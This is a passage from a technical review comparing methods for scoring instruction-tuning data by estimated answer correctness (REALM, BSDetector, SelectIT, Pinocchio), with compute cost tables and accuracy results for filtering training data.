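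The real-data tests favor REALM because the researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the verified labels. REALM requires a record of who wrote each label and a fixed list of options. But most instruction datasets have free-text responses, and in many, a single model wrote them all. If most annotators share a misconception, REALM may treat them as reliable.

### What consistency scoring costs

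BSDetector needs five sampled answers and two follow-up calls per pair, so 50,000 pairs require 350,000 calls. The number of tokens depends on the data. Suppose the average prompt has 100 tokens, the target 150, the instructions for each call 100, each step-by-step answer 250 and each follow-up reply 100.

| Step | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sampled answers | 250,000 | 50 million | 62.5 million |
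| Two follow-up questions | 100,000 | 35 million | 10 million |
| Total | 350,000 | 85 million | 72.5 million |

The small NLI model also makes 500,000 comparisons, ten for each pair.

Training on a token takes three times as much computation as reading or writing it, by the usual estimate, which Ivison and colleagues also use. Fine-tuning for three passes over the same pairs processes 37.5 million tokens, which takes as much computation as reading or writing 112.5 million. Scoring reads or writes 157.5 million tokens, so it takes 1.4 times as much computation as fine-tuning. Processing each prompt once for all five samples would save 40 million tokens and make the two about equal.

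Training on half the data then saves only about a third of the computation used for scoring. A developer who wants to save computation would therefore do better with a random half. Confidence scoring makes sense if it improves the model, or if several training runs will use the same scores. Scoring also takes much more computation for models that reason at length. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the samples alone total 500 million tokens.

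Direct scoring with a prompt of the same length takes 50,000 calls and 17.5 million input tokens. SelectIT uses five rating prompts, so each model processes 87.5 million input tokens and generates almost no output. Running SelectIT on a 7B model alone takes a little over half as much compute as BSDetector, but running it on all three Llama-2 models takes about seven times as much as running BSDetector on the 7B model.

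### A cheaper estimator

A small model trained to recognise wrong answers can score responses without sampling. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 32,419 responses by seven recent models to questions from 20 benchmarks, marked each as right or wrong, and trained a model to predict the probability that a response is correct from a single pass over the question and response. On new questions its AUROC was 0.863, and a version with only 0.8 billion parameters did about as well. Scoring 50,000 question-response pairs with the small version would take about 1% of the computation that BSDetector needs with a 7B model.

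Pinocchio also handled hard questions better than sampling-based methods. On 700 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to hard questions, of which 21% were right, it had an AUROC of 0.811. Semantic entropy and self-consistency were both near 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and taking 40 samples instead of 10 did not help semantic entropy. On trivia, the same sampling procedure reached 0.740. Hayes and colleagues attribute the failure on hard questions to wrong solutions that the model repeats and to NLI models that cannot compare long texts. They did not test BSDetector, whose step-by-step prompt and self-reflection might have helped.

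Hayes and colleagues suggest using Pinocchio to filter training data, and report that the most confident half of the responses was 90.9% accurate. But they don't report fine-tuning a model on that half, so there is no evidence yet that this filter improves training. They also don't state which responses they filtered. On their main test set, they could keep only 27 to 35% of the responses at 90% accuracy, depending on the model, so the 90.9% figure probably comes from an easier set.

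Pinocchio may also work less well on instruction data than on benchmarks. Its AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.813 without labels identifying the benchmark and the model that wrote the response, and an instruction dataset often lacks both. Part of its success comes from recognising hard questions, so its AUROC was lower, at 0.726, when it had to rank right and wrong responses to the same question. A filter that keeps the half of the data Pinocchio is most confident about would therefore tend to keep easy prompts, but in the *OpenThoughts* tests the difficult coding questions made the best training data.
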